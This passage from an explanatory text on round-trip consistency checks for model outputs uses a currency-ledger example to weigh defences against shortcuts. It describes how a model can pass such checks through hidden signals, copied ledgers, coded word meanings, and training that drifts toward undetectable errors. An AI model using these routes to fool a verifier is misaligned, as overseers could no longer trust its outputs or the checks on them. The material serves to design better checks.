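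Freezing the backward network is also only a partial defence against hidden signals. Chu and colleagues made a fixed backward network produce a chosen photograph by adjusting only the map. A forward model could in principle learn to exploit a frozen network in the same way, although it would need a stronger signal than if the backward network were being trained too.

**An information bottleneck** works if the tester knows what might carry the extra information. For a ledger, a program could delete attached files, comments and stray spaces before the backward step, but it might also delete a record that the undo instruction needs, causing a false alarm. A length cap can't stop a model from returning the dollar ledger, which is about as long as the euro ledger. The length limit on the English messages also didn't stop "punk" from meaning "child". Paraphrasing can break a code that depends on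 exact wording, but a false statement would still be false after paraphrasing, as in the tests on activation descriptions.

**An uninformative baseline** requires one more backward run per item. It shows how much of the score the backward step could get from context, and a high baseline can also mean that the comparison is too lenient. But an exact copy of the original still gets the highest possible forward lift. When the original and the output have the same format, the tester can catch this with little extra work by also computing $\text{sim}(x, y)$. If the euro ledger is nearly identical to the dollar ledger, the model hasn't converted it.

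**Planting known errors** measures how often wrong outputs pass, which is the $w$ in the bookkeeper's calculation, but it doesn't block any shortcut. The tester damages some intermediate outputs in known ways, runs the backward step on them and counts how many pass. If none of 100 planted errors passes, the true pass rate for that kind of error is probably below 3%.

The overall rate depends on the mix of errors:

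$$w = \sum_k p_k w_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of wrong outputs with error $k$, and $w_k$ is how often that error passes. The figures below are invented.

| Error | How often it passes | Share of wrong outputs before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing payment | 2% | 80% | 10% |
| Wrong total | 70% | 15% | 10% |
| Copied ledger | 100% | 5% | 80% |
| Overall ($w$) | | 17% | 87% |

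The check hasn't changed, but training has shifted the errors towards those it can't detect, so an estimate of $w$ from before training would be badly out of date.

Planted errors can also be easier to catch than real ones, as they were in Mei and Douglas's tests on formal mathematics. Mistakes that both models share are especially hard to plant. If a tester changes the euro amounts to match a wrong exchange rate, the backward model will expose the change unless it uses the same wrong rate.

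A tester can find out where the backward step gets its information by changing one visible detail. If the tester changes a payment in the euro ledger from 90 to 45, the reconstruction should show 50 dollars instead of 100. If it still shows 100, the backward step got that amount from somewhere else, such as an attached copy, a hidden signal or a bank statement in the same folder. It may also have calculated the amount from the total, so the tester would need to change the total to match before drawing a conclusion.
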